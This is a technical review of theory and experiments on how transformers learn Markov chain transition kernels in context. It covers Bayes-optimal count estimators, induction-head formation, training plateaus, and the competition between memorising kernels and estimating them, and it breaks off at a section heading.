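# How transformers learn Markov chain transitions in context: theory and limits of recovery

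## Markov chains, parents and in-context prediction

In-context learning is the ability of a trained neural network to pick up a pattern from its input and use it without any change to its weights. Large language models do this routinely, but natural text is too irregular for exact analysis, so theorists study Markov chains, which are random sequences whose statistics fit in a small table. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, receives a sequence from a chain that was not in its training data and predicts the next item. To predict well, it must estimate the chain's transition probabilities from that sequence alone.

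The task appeals to researchers because classical statistics already gives the best answer. They can compare a network's output with that answer number by number, and in simplified models they can prove that training leads to it.

### Chains, kernels and parents

A Markov chain over a finite set of tokens is a random sequence in which the distribution of the next token depends only on the current one. The transition kernel is the table of those distributions, with one row for each current token. For example, the kernel of a chain on two tokens, A and B, has four entries. After A, the chain moves to B with probability 0.3 and stays at A with probability 0.7. After B, it moves to A with probability 0.1 and stays at B with probability 0.9.

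A stationary distribution is a distribution over tokens that one step of the chain leaves unchanged. For this chain it puts 1/4 on A and 3/4 on B, because the flow from A to B (0.25 × 0.3) then equals the flow back (0.75 × 0.1). From any starting token, the distance between the current token's distribution and the stationary one is multiplied by 0.6 at each step. A finite chain converges to its stationary distribution if every token can eventually reach every other and the chain has no fixed period, and most theorems in the area assume both conditions. The stationary distribution also determines how much evidence a sequence provides about each row. In 1,000 tokens from this chain, A appears about 250 times, which gives about 250 draws from the row of A.

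In many sequences, the next token depends on more than the one just before it. The order of a chain is the number of immediately preceding tokens on which the next one depends, so the example has order 1. *Unveiling Induction Heads* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) uses a more flexible description based on a fixed set of lags, the distances from a token back to the earlier positions that directly affect it. Those positions are the token's parents, and the tuple of tokens at those positions is its history. The kernel has one row for each history.

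The choice of lags greatly affects the size of the transition table. With 10 possible tokens, parents at lags 1 and 3 give 100 histories, one per row. The same process is also a chain of order 3, but a table that includes the irrelevant token at lag 2 has 1,000 rows because it repeats each of those 100 rows ten times. A predictor that knows the parents can pool the repeated rows, which is why much of the theory concerns how a network finds the parents.

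Describing dependencies by lags treats every position alike. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) drop that restriction in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent* and describe the dependencies by a directed acyclic graph. Its nodes are the positions in the sequence, and an arrow runs from position $j$ to a later position $i$ if token $j$ directly affects token $i$. Arrows only run forward, so there are no cycles. Positions without parents are called roots. An ordinary Markov chain has an arrow from each position to the next, while a list of input–output pairs has arrows only from each odd position to the even position after it. The same transition kernel is used throughout the graph, even if the arrows follow no regular pattern.

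### The shared experiment

Most studies in this literature train the transformer the same way. Researchers draw a transition kernel at random from a fixed distribution, called the prior, and sample a sequence from that kernel. They give the transformer the sequence as its prompt, compare its predicted next-token distribution with the token that actually follows, and adjust the weights to reduce the error. They then discard the kernel and draw another. In the basic version, the graph and the prior stay the same throughout training and only the kernel changes.

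In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) study first-order Markov chains, mostly with two or three possible tokens, and score the prediction at every position. Nichani and colleagues score only the last prediction, and they draw the final token of the prompt uniformly at random so that every row of the transition kernel counts equally in the loss. Chen and colleagues remove this uniform draw.

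The error measure is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log f(x_{T+1} \mid x_1,\dots,x_T)$, where $f$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. In base 2 a probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. For a history $u$ with true row $\pi_u$, the expected loss splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log f] = H(\pi_u) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_u \,\|\, f).$$

The entropy $H(\pi_u)$ is the randomness of the chain itself, which no predictor can remove. The rest of the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the prediction equals the true row. Chen and colleagues point out that minimising the loss therefore means making the prediction match the true row.

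### Counting, and what to add to the counts

Suppose the prompt is A B A C A B A. The last token is A, so the prediction depends on the row of A. Earlier in the prompt A occurred three times, and the tokens that followed it were B, C and B. The count estimator predicts with these frequencies: B with probability 2/3, C with probability 1/3, and A with probability 0. In general it is

$$\hat\pi(m \mid u) = \frac{N_u(m)}{N_u},$$

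where $N_u(m)$ is the number of times token $m$ followed history $u$ in the prompt and $N_u$ is the total over all $m$. With several parents, $u$ is a tuple and the formula stands. On an irregular graph, the count runs over the arrows instead of over neighbouring positions. For a first-order chain in which every token keeps recurring, the estimate converges to the true row as the prompt grows.

On short prompts, the estimator can assign probability zero to the token that comes next. After A B A C A B A, for example, it assigns probability zero to A because A has not yet followed A, so the loss is infinite if the next token is A. Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant inside the logarithm. A principled correction uses the prior.

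The usual prior is the Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over probability vectors $p$ with density proportional to $\prod_m p_m^{\alpha_m-1}$. If every $\alpha_m$ is 1, all vectors are equally likely. Smaller values favour lopsided rows and larger ones favour nearly uniform rows. Now let each row of the kernel be an independent draw from this distribution. The tokens seen after history $u$ have likelihood $\prod_m p_m^{N_u(m)}$. Multiplying the two expressions gives another Dirichlet density, with parameters $\alpha_m + N_u(m)$, and its mean is the prediction:

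$$\mathbb{E}[\pi_u(m) \mid x_1,\dots,x_T] = \frac{N_u(m)+\alpha_m}{N_u+\sum_j \alpha_j}.$$

The rule adds a constant $\alpha_m$ to each count and then normalises. Edelman and colleagues give it for first-order chains, and D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) give it for any order in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*. Setting every $\alpha_m$ to 1 is called Laplace smoothing. With three tokens, it gives probabilities of 3/6 for B, 2/6 for C and 1/6 for A on the example prompt, so the loss is about 2.6 bits if another A follows. With $\alpha_m = 0.1$, the probabilities are 0.64, 0.33 and 0.03, because a row with a near-zero entry is quite plausible under that prior. As $N_u$ grows, the constant matters less and the rule approaches plain counting.

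This posterior mean is the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected loss when the prior is known but the kernel is not. Averaged over every kernel compatible with the prompt, the next token's distribution is exactly this mean, so by the loss decomposition above, any other prediction adds a KL divergence to the expected loss. The simple formula depends on the rows being independent. If histories with the same most recent token tend to have similar rows, the best predictor also uses evidence from related histories, and adding a constant is no longer enough. Edelman and colleagues also draw the first token from the chain's stationary distribution, so that token carries a little information about the whole kernel and the rule is only approximately optimal, though the error becomes negligible on long prompts.

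### What the weights can hold

Because each sequence has a new kernel, storing any particular kernel in the weights would not help the model. Training can still teach it what the sequences have in common, namely the family of sources and the prior, as Feder and Urbanke (2026) emphasise in *Learning Source Structure*. In their simplest demonstration, they trained one two-layer transformer on flips of coins with a bias of either 0.2 or 0.8, and another on coins with any bias between 0 and 1, then tested both on the 0.2 and 0.8 coins. Over 256 predictions, the specialised model's total loss was 2.293 bits lower, compared with a difference of 2.290 bits between the two corresponding Bayes-optimal predictors, so the model had learned its prior almost exactly. In the Markov task, the analogous shared knowledge is the constant to add to the counts and, if the graph is fixed, the positions of the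 parents.

When training reuses a finite set of kernels, a network can store them all in its weights and use the prompt only to identify the active one. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this case in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, drawing $K$ kernels over 10 tokens before training and reusing them throughout. This strategy works on shorter prompts than estimating the kernel from transition frequencies. Each further token multiplies the odds in favour of the correct stored kernel by some factor on average, so the odds grow exponentially, whereas the error of a frequency estimate falls only as the inverse square root of the number of observations. However, the strategy fails on any kernel outside the stored set.

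In experiments by Gibson and colleagues, the transformer's strategy depended on $K$. It memorised the training kernels when $K$ was below one threshold, but above that threshold it abruptly learned to estimate transitions from the prompt. For moderately larger $K$ this ability was temporary, and with enough further training the network switched to the memorised kernels. The temporary phase lasted longer and longer as $K$ approached a certain value, so Gibson and colleagues infer a second threshold beyond which estimation persists. This inference is reasonable, but it is an extrapolation.

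The size of the network matters too. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained transformers on between 1 and 10,000 fixed kernels over 30 tokens. Large networks memorised the kernels when there were few and learned to estimate when there were many. Small networks trained on many kernels did neither. Randomly relabelling tokens could substitute for a variety of kernels. Networks trained on a single kernel, with its tokens relabelled for each sequence, performed about as well on unseen kernels as networks trained on an unlimited supply. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that variety also moves networks from memorising to generalising on draws from urns and on linear regression.

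The training theorems of Nichani and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues average over the whole prior, which rules out memorising a finite set of chains. This is an idealisation, because real training sets are finite.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer turns each token into a vector and then updates the vectors in layers. The component that moves information between positions is the attention head. At position $i$ it gives every position $j \le i$ a score $a_{ij}$, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and outputs the weighted average of the vectors $h_j$ at those positions:

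$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{l \le i} e^{a_{il}}}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, h_j .$$

The attention score can depend on content, position, or both. If it is very high at lag 1 and low elsewhere, the head copies the previous token. If it is high wherever the content matches some pattern, the head averages over the matching positions. Position affects the score through the positional encoding. A relative encoding assigns a number to each lag, which is enough for a chain with fixed lags. An irregular graph needs an encoding of absolute positions, because the parent of position 7 may be one step back and the parent of position 8 five steps back.

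A layer can contain several parallel heads, and many transformers also pass each vector through a small feed-forward network between attention layers. Standard transformers add a head's output to the existing vector, which mixes old and new information. Nichani and colleagues study a disentangled transformer, which has only attention layers and appends each output instead, so each piece of information keeps its own coordinates. They prove that it can compute the same functions as an ordinary attention-only transformer. Two attention layers are enough to count transitions in a first-order chain. The first puts each token's parent beside it, and the second averages the tokens whose parent matches the prompt's last token. Researchers call this circuit an induction head.

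### Measuring dependence

Whether training can pick out the right parent depends on how much each earlier position reveals about the current token. The theory measures this with divergences between distributions. Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), in *Information Theory*, give the general definition. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$, the f-divergence between distributions $P$ and $Q$ on a finite set is

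$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right),$$

assuming that $Q$ gives every outcome positive probability. The choice $f(x) = x\log x$ yields the KL divergence, and $f(x) = (x-1)^2$ yields the chi-squared divergence. The mutual information of two variables is the divergence between their joint distribution and the distribution they would have if they were independent:

$$I_f(Y;Z) = D_f(P_{Y,Z}\,\|\,P_Y \otimes P_Z).$$

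For both choices it is zero exactly when $Y$ and $Z$ are independent.

The two-token chain from the start makes this concrete. Write $\mu$ for its stationary distribution. The chi-squared mutual information between neighbouring tokens is

$$\sum_{s,s'} \frac{\mu(s)\,\pi(s' \mid s)^2}{\mu(s')} - 1 = 0.49 + 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.81 - 1 = 0.36 .$$

For tokens two steps apart it falls to about 0.13. The KL version falls from 0.24 bits to 0.09 bits. The scales differ but the ranking is the same, and it has to be. If $W \to Y \to Z$ is a Markov chain, so that $W$ affects $Z$ only through $Y$, the data processing inequality states that

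$$I_f(W;Z) \le I_f(Y;Z).$$

In the sequence, $W$ is the token two steps back, $Y$ is the parent and $Z$ is the current token. Replacing $Y$ by $W$ is a random operation that leaves $Z$ unchanged. It turns the joint distribution of $Y$ and $Z$ into that of $W$ and $Z$, and the product of the marginals of $Y$ and $Z$ into that of $W$ and $Z$. Each ratio $P/Q$ after the operation is an average of the earlier ratios, and because $f$ is convex, this averaging cannot increase the total.

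The inequality suggests a way to find a single unknown parent, which is to compute the mutual information between the current token and each earlier one and choose the token with the largest value. The calculation has to hold the kernel fixed and average over kernels afterwards, because all tokens in a sequence share one unknown kernel and would otherwise look dependent at any distance. Other tokens can also tie with the parent. In a chain that always cycles through A, B and C in order, for example, every earlier token determines the current one. Recovery theorems therefore need assumptions that guarantee an information gap, a margin by which the true parent's mutual information exceeds that of any other token.

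### Representation, training and data

"Transformers learn Markov chains in context" can mean quite different things. The weakest claim, about representation, is that some setting of the weights computes the right estimator. Edelman and colleagues prove this for first-order chains by writing down the weights of a two-layer, attention-only transformer with one head per layer. Their construction does not show that training reaches those weights.

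Nichani and colleagues raise this objection to earlier constructions for other in-context tasks. For their own task, they prove that if each position has at most one parent, gradient descent on a simplified two-layer model brings the loss close to its minimum, and the first layer ends up encoding the graph. For several parents per position, they prove only that a transformer can represent a solution, which they do by construction, but transformers trained in their experiments converged to the same pattern as the construction.

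Prompt length limits how well any predictor can estimate a row. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens and one parent, a 1,000-token prompt shows each history about 100 times if histories are equally common, which is enough to estimate a probability of 0.3 to within about 0.05. With three parents there are 1,000 histories, each appearing about once, so even a perfect counting circuit would have too little data for a good estimate. The number of training sequences needed to find that circuit is a separate question. The training theorem of Nichani and colleagues gives no figure for it because the theorem uses the population loss, an exact average over all possible sequences.

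## First-order chains: how the two-layer solution appears in training

### One prompt, layer by layer

On the prompt A B A C A B A, whose last token is A, an induction head computes the following:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | A | C | A | B | A |
| Predecessor, copied in layer 1 | – | A | B | A | C | A | B |
| Attention weight in layer 2 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

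The first layer uses only position, and the second uses only content. The second layer compares the current token, A, with the copied predecessors and finds matches at positions 2, 4 and 6. The tokens there are B, C and B, so their average equals the count estimator's prediction. (Position 1 has no predecessor, and an attention head there can only attend to position 1 itself. This can add one false count, which the table leaves out and which is negligible on long prompts.)

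The prediction depends on how sharply the second layer attends. If every match has attention score $c$ and every other position has score 0, each match has weight $e^c/(3e^c+4)$. At $c=5$ the prediction is 0.66 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.01 for A, and a larger $c$ brings it closer to exact counting. At $c=0$ all seven positions have equal weight, so the layer returns the token frequencies, which are 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. This is the unigram predictor, which ignores the order of the tokens. The bigram predictor uses pairs of neighbouring tokens, so for a first-order chain it is the count estimator, with or without smoothing.

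In the construction by Edelman and colleagues, each vector has three blocks of coordinates, one for the token, one for its predecessor and one for the output. The last step is inexact because a transformer exponentiates its final scores to get probabilities. The scores should therefore be logarithms of the frequencies, but attention produces the frequencies themselves. In practice, a linear approximation to the logarithm gets close to the Bayes-optimal loss.

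### Plateau and drop

In 2024, Edelman and colleagues trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on chains with two or three states, drawing every row of the kernel from the flat Dirichlet prior. The tiny models used 16-dimensional vectors and 100-token sequences, and each run took under ten minutes on one consumer graphics card. Throughout training, the researchers measured the KL divergence between the model's last prediction in each sequence and the predictions of uniform, unigram and bigram reference predictors.

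The loss fell quickly, barely improved for a long stretch, and then dropped sharply to nearly the Bayes-optimal level. The model began close to the uniform predictor. During the plateau, it was much closer to the unigram predictor than to the bigram predictor. During the second drop, its divergence from the bigram predictor fell while its divergence from the unigram predictor rose. The attention maps changed correspondingly, and by the end of training the first layer attended to the previous token and the second layer attended to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token.

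In the middle stage, the network predicts from token frequencies alone, which already removes much of the avoidable loss. For two states and a long prompt, the average loss exceeds the entropy of the chain by about 0.31 bits for a uniform guess and about 0.12 bits for the unigram predictor, a reduction of roughly three fifths. A network can compute token frequencies without any coordination between its layers.

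The pattern is robust within this small setting. Ten runs with different random seeds went through the same stages, though plateau lengths varied slightly. Adding feed-forward layers only made the curves noisier. With eight states, the unigram stage became visible only at 200 tokens per sequence, because random chains with more states tend to have nearly uniform stationary distributions. One-layer transformers stayed at the unigram level even with eight times as much training.

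To test whether the plateau is a useful step towards the induction head or a detour, Edelman and colleagues trained models on three-state kernels that were doubly stochastic, so that the columns as well as the rows sum to one. Such a kernel has a uniform stationary distribution, so token frequencies carry no information about the kernel. For comparison, they trained other models on a mixture of 75% doubly stochastic chains and 25% sequences of independent draws, for which the unigram predictor is asymptotically optimal.

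The models without the unigram signal learned much faster, even when tested on the full range of kernels. Both groups saw the same number of doubly stochastic sequences, so the slower group saw a third more data in total. The slower models ended up slightly better on the full range of kernels, as expected from their more varied training. The difference in speed is good evidence that the unigram signal delays the induction head, at least in models of this size.

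### Two gradient steps

Edelman and colleagues also analysed a stripped-down model with two sets of weights. A vector $v$ determines the first layer's attention weight $a_j$ on each lag $j$, and a matrix $W$ determines how strongly the current token matches each copied token. The final score for token $s$ after a prompt of length $T$ is

$$f_s = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[x_i = s] \sum_j a_j\, W_{x_T,\,x_{i-j}} .$$

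If all the attention is on lag 1 and $W$ is the identity matrix, this score counts transitions. If every entry of $W$ is the same, the score counts tokens.

Both $v$ and $W$ start at zero. On the first step $v$ cannot move, because with $W=0$ the output is zero whatever the attention weights are. $W$ does move. For a kernel $\pi$ with stationary distribution $\mu$ on $k$ tokens, the leading part of the update to entry $(a,b)$ is proportional to

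$$T\,\mu(a)\,\mu(b)\Big(\sum_s \pi(s\mid a)\,\mu(s) - \frac1k\Big).$$

Averaged over random two-state kernels, the first update to $W$ is larger on the diagonal than off it, so after one step $W$ is roughly a multiple of the identity plus a constant matrix. On the second step, the identity part gives $v$ a gradient whose largest entry is at lag 1. If the first step is tiny and the second is much larger, the output becomes a weighted sum of transition counts and token counts, with more weight on the transition counts.

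The second layer learns first, and the first layer can learn only once the second has begun to match tokens. Edelman and colleagues prove this for two states with the flat prior, and for any fixed number of states when the chains are a mixture of doubly stochastic kernels and independent draws. Two training steps do not produce the finished count estimator, and their result is much weaker than the convergence theorem of Nichani and colleagues.

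The calculation is also hard to reconcile with the doubly stochastic experiment. For a doubly stochastic kernel every $\mu(s)$ equals $1/k$, so the bracket above is zero and the leading part of the first update disappears. In the mixture, essentially all of the first step's signal comes from the independent draws, which slowed training in the experiment. The two-step analysis explains the order in which the layers learn, but not why removing the unigram signal speeds up training in a real transformer.

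During training the first layer also developed a preference for odd lags, even though only lag 1 is useful. Edelman and colleagues suspect that the kernel's eigenvalues are responsible, which is plausible for two states. If $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of switching state, the dependence between tokens $n$ steps apart scales as $\lambda^n$, where $\lambda = 1-p-q$. The gradient multiplies this by the dependence over one step, which gives $\lambda^{n+1}$. Under the flat prior $\lambda$ is as likely to be negative as positive, so odd powers largely cancel on average, leaving the even powers, which correspond to odd lags.

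### Why training stalls

Analyzing two gradient steps explains little about a plateau that lasts for thousands. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) explains the plateau through the shape of the loss. A $k$-gram estimator predicts the next token from counts, using the last $k-1$ tokens as its history, so $k=1$ gives the unigram predictor and $k=2$ the bigram predictor. The paper's main result is that every $k$-gram estimator with $k \le n$ corresponds to a point where the gradient is nearly zero when the data come from an $n$-gram source.

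The argument starts from a formula for the gradient. Write $f$ for the vector of predicted probabilities and $\pi_u$ for the true row of the kernel. Because the predicted probabilities always sum to one, the derivative of the expected loss with respect to a parameter $\theta_i$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\langle f - \pi_u,\; \partial_{\theta_i} \log f \big\rangle .$$

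The first factor is the prediction error, and the second is the sensitivity of the prediction to the parameter. If, for a given kernel, this sensitivity depends only on the last $k-1$ tokens, the errors matter only through their average over all earlier tokens. That average is zero if the model correctly predicts the next token from those $k-1$ tokens.

The two-token chain from the previous section, with stationary probabilities of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B, shows the cancellation. On a long prompt, the unigram predictor gives B a probability of 0.75 after either token, whereas the true value is 0.3 after A and 0.9 after B. The prediction is 0.45 too high after A and 0.15 too low after B. Weighted by how often each token occurs, these errors are $0.25\times0.45$ and $-0.75\times0.15$, which sum to zero. To reduce the loss, a small change in the weights would have to lower the prediction after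 A and raise it after B, but at the unigram point no single parameter can do this to first order.

Varre and colleagues build these points explicitly in a simplified disentangled transformer. One first-layer head copies the token at lag 1, another the token at lag 2, and so on, and switching off the heads beyond lag $k-1$ leaves a $k$-gram estimator. If $c$ is the scale of the attention scores, the gradient at that point is at most of order

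$$\sqrt{c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\pi_k - \pi_k\|^2 + T\sqrt{c}\,e^{-c},$$

where $\hat\pi_k$ is the $k$-gram estimate and $\pi_k$ is the true next-token distribution given the last $k-1$ tokens. The first term comes from the limited length of the prompt and the second from attention that is not perfectly sharp. Varre and colleagues give an exponential rate in $T$ for the first term. That looks too optimistic, since the mean squared error of an observed frequency normally falls only as $1/T$. The conclusion survives, because with $c$ proportional to $T$ the gradient goes to zero at either rate.

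Their experiments match this account. In one, they used trigram data (order 2) with five tokens, prompts of length 32 and two first-layer heads. Both heads first attended uniformly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token, which made the model a bigram estimator with a redundant head. Then one head shifted its attention to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped again. Edelman and colleagues had seen the same stepwise progression from uniform to unigram, bigram and trigram predictions in a model with three heads per layer.

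The theorem concerns single points, so it doesn't establish whether training will reach them, how long it will stay there, or where it will go next. Under a uniform prior over trigram kernels, the token at lag 1 is no more informative than the token at lag 2. Varre and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, estimators using only lag 2 are also nearly stationary, like the bigram estimator. Something other than stationarity must therefore determine which of these estimators training reaches first.

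### How training leaves the plateau

For first-order chains, Gibson and colleagues (2026) have worked out much of how training leaves the unigram plateau. They used the symmetry between tokens to reduce an attention-only transformer to eight numbers plus its positional weights, and found that two quantities dominate. One, $\delta$, is the first layer's extra score for the previous token. The other, $\beta$, is the second layer's score for a match between the current token and what the first layer copied. Both are near zero on the plateau.

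Neither quantity helps much alone, because a copied predecessor has no effect until the second layer uses it for matching, and matching has little value until the first layer copies the right token. The benefit is, to a first approximation, proportional to the product $\beta\delta$, so the plateau is a saddle. The loss falls whether both become positive or both become negative, but training reliably reaches the positive side.

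Two weak biases in the data account for this:

- Averaged over random kernels, a chain is slightly more likely than chance to return to the token it visited two steps earlier. This pushes $\delta$ up at a rate of order $1/T$. It is the same effect that favours odd lags in the two-state model.
- When a token often follows the current one, the tokens before it include slightly more copies of the current token than usual. Even a first layer that averages over all earlier positions picks this up, and it pushes $\beta$ up at a rate of order $(\log T)/T$.

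Once both are of order one, the exponentials in the attention weights dominate and the loss falls abruptly. In theory, the plateau lasts about $T/\log T$ training steps when only the last prediction counts toward the loss, so the induction head appears later with longer prompts, even though they contain more evidence.

Gibson and colleagues checked the mechanism by resampling the second-to-last token of each sequence, which removes the first bias but leaves the long-range statistics unchanged. As predicted, $\delta$ then grew with the square of training time instead of linearly. The predicted scaling with prompt length also held in a more standard transformer trained by stochastic gradient descent, but more elaborate optimisers and position encodings introduced effects that the theory does not capture. This is a limitation because practitioners mostly use such optimisers.

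*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that training its model similarly reduces to changing 19 numbers, three of which make up the induction head. When only those three were trained, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly faster.

### From one chain to thousands

These results assume a new kernel for every sequence. For a single fixed kernel, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention with Markov* that a one-layer transformer can store the kernel in its weights and ignore all but the current token. They also prove that when the input and output embeddings share weights and the two switching probabilities sum to more than one, there is a bad local minimum at which the model predicts only the stationary distribution.

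Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, filled in the range between. They trained two-layer transformers on a fixed set of $K$ kernels over 10 tokens, with $K$ between 4 and 2,048 and sequences of 512 tokens. Four predictors explained the models' behaviour. Two were the unigram and bigram predictors. The other two look up the stored kernels $\pi^{(1)},\dots,\pi^{(K)}$ and weight each one by how well it fits the prompt. If training uses all kernels equally often, the better of these predicts

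$$f(m) = \sum_{r=1}^{K} w_r\, \pi^{(r)}(m \mid x_T), \qquad w_r \propto \prod_{j=2}^{T} \pi^{(r)}(x_j \mid x_{j-1}).$$

The cruder version computes the weights from token frequencies alone. Park and colleagues tested whether a model relied on transitions by shuffling the prompt, which destroys the transitions but keeps the token frequencies the same.

At a fixed step early in training, the error on unseen chains dropped abruptly when the number of training kernels reached about 64. With 128 kernels, the induction head formed after roughly 600 steps and the error fell on both familiar and unseen chains, but it later rose again on unseen chains. Looking up the right stored kernel gives a lower training loss than estimating it from the context, so gradient descent slowly moves the model towards lookup, even though lookup fails on new chains.

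Gibson and colleagues later studied the same task and gave values for the two thresholds in $K$ described earlier. In their main model, which had feed-forward layers, 64-dimensional vectors and prompts of up to 256 tokens, the lower threshold was about 94 kernels. Near this threshold, random initialisation determined the outcome. Of 64 runs, some formed an induction head early and others had not formed one after 50,000 iterations.

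They attribute this threshold to a race between forming an induction head and memorising the kernels. The time needed to form an induction head hardly depends on $K$, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more kernels. Whichever circuit predicts better early in training receives more of the gradient, leaving less for the other to learn from. Two interventions support this account. Slowing only the first layer's learning of attention to the previous token roughly doubled the threshold without changing the architecture. Supplying the identity of the chain to the last feed-forward layer, which makes memorising easier, raised the threshold about tenfold.

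The upper threshold seems to depend on capacity instead. A power-law fit to the length of the temporary estimating phase gives an estimate near 7,000 kernels, and extrapolating the share of kernels that the network memorised gives about 5,000. The two estimates are close enough to make a limit of this size plausible.

### Two circuits

The estimating network uses the induction head from the start of this section. Memorising networks use something quite different, which Gibson and colleagues call a task recognition head. They found it by cutting one connection at a time and measuring the effect on the prediction. In its final form, the first attention layer again copies the previous token, but the second no longer looks for matches. It averages over the whole prompt:

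$$\varphi = \frac1T \sum_i \lambda(x_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad f = \psi(x_T, \varphi).$$

Here $\lambda$ is the function that the first feed-forward layer computes, which maps each pair of neighbouring tokens to a vector, and $\psi$ is the second feed-forward layer, which combines the average $\varphi$ with the current token to produce the stored row. The function $\lambda$ has to be nonlinear. If it were a sum of one vector for each token in the pair, the average would contain only token frequencies and no information about transitions.

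A transplant experiment is strong evidence that $\varphi$ identifies the chain. When Gibson and colleagues took $\varphi$ from a sequence generated by one chain and inserted it while the network processed a sequence from another, the network predicted with the first chain's kernel. Over training, the information in $\varphi$ about which chain was active also rose towards its maximum of $\log_2 K$ bits.

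But this circuit does not have to memorise. Gibson and colleagues found that a minimal version with no induction head learned to estimate new kernels when training was diverse enough and $\varphi$ had at least about as many coordinates as the kernel has entries, which is 100 for 10 tokens. Evenly spread attention in the second layer is therefore not proof of memorisation. In the minimal version, the bottleneck was the decoder $\psi$. Removing one of its hidden layers cut the number of kernels the model could usefully store by a factor of ten, while adding a layer to the encoder $\lambda$ made almost no difference.

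### Width, and chains unlike the training set

Wider networks can store more kernels, so they need to be trained on more of them before they rely on estimation instead. Park and colleagues found that making their model's vectors four times as long raised the required number sixteenfold, to 1,024. Kernels for two-token chains have only two free parameters and are so easy to store that the model almost never relied on estimation, even with 2,048 of them. Edelman and colleagues did get an induction head with two tokens, but they never reused a kernel.

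Lepage and colleagues found that only the larger networks learned to estimate. They varied the vector length from 8 to 512, with 1,000-token sequences and lopsided rows (a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1). The networks that failed had vectors of up to 32 coordinates, and Lepage and colleagues note that this limit roughly equals the number of distinct tokens, which was 30. Their result is compatible with the apparently opposite finding above, because a network needs enough width to represent the tokens separately, and beyond that point more width also gives it more room to memorise.

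The attention maps match the circuits described above. Memorising networks attended evenly to the whole prompt, and estimating networks showed the induction pattern. Networks that were too small attended almost evenly, though their second-layer attention varied with position in a wavy pattern. All these results were measured at a single point, after 10,000 training steps, so they cannot show whether estimation was lasting or temporary.

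Lepage and colleagues also tested the learned estimator on other priors and vocabulary sizes. A standard model did very well near the Dirichlet parameter it was trained on, but its loss rose considerably as the rows of the transition matrix became more even. It also did worse on smaller vocabularies, and it could not handle vocabularies of more than 30 tokens because it had no vectors for the additional tokens.

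To remedy this, Lepage and colleagues gave the tokens new random orthogonal vectors in every sequence, so that the model could not rely on any particular token. At first this stopped induction heads from forming. They suspect that copying the previous token on top of the current one scrambled the two, and adding blank coordinates to each vector fixed the problem. The resulting model was larger, with four layers of two heads each. It was slightly worse than the standard model near the training prior, but its loss rose less when the prior changed. On chains with more than twice as many tokens as in training, it was only slightly worse than the smoothed count estimator.

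## One parent at an unknown position: the gradient as an information measure

In a first-order chain, every parent is at lag 1, so the first attention layer only has to learn one lag. Nichani and colleagues proved in 2024 that gradient descent can also find parents at irregular positions, where one token's parent may be the token next to it and another's may be far back in the prompt. Their proof relies on showing that, early in training, the gradient of the first layer is largest at the true parent, where its size is proportional to a mutual information.

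### The task and the reduced model

The task has one hidden graph, fixed throughout training. Each position has at most one parent, so the graph is a collection of trees. Each sequence has its own kernel $\pi$, drawn from the prior. Each root is sampled from the stationary distribution $\mu$ of $\pi$, and every other token from the row of $\pi$ that corresponds to its parent's token. The exception is the last token of the prompt, $s_T$, which has no parent and is sampled uniformly from the $S$ possible tokens. The network must predict $s_{T+1}$, which is sampled from the row for $s_T$.

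Suppose the prompt is B A A B C A, where position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of position 4, and position 3 is the parent of position 5. The last token is A, so the count estimator uses the positions whose parent holds A. These are positions 4 and 5, which contain B and C, so each of those tokens gets probability 1/2. Counting neighbouring pairs, as one would for a chain, uses the wrong graph and therefore gives the wrong prediction, with probability 1/2 each for A and B.

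Nichani and colleagues first trained a complete two-layer disentangled transformer with one head per layer. With 10 tokens and prompts of length 20, this model has 5,700 weights, which all started at zero. Only three blocks of weights grew noticeably: the scores between positions in the first layer, the scores between tokens in the second, and the block that copies the result to the output. For the theorems, the researchers fixed the output block and set everything else outside the first two blocks to zero. That leaves two trainable matrices with 310 relevant entries. With $w_{ij}$ for the first layer's attention weights, which the softmax (the exponential formula given earlier) computes from the scores $A^{(1)}_{ij}$, the reduced model is

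$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, A^{(2)}_{s_T,\, s_j}, \qquad f(m) = \frac{\sum_i e^{z_i}\,\mathbf 1[s_i = m]}{\sum_i e^{z_i}} .$$

Let $A^{(1)}$ be very large at each position's parent and zero elsewhere, and let $A^{(2)}$ be $\beta$ times the identity. The score $z_i$ is then $\beta$ if the parent's token equals $s_T$ and 0 if not, so for large $\beta$ the model is an induction head that counts transitions from parent to child in the graph instead of between neighbouring positions. Roots have no parent, so they attend evenly to all positions up to their own. Their score is only a fraction of $\beta$ unless all the tokens at those positions equal $s_T$, which is rare except at the very start of the prompt.

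### Why the gradient is largest at the parent

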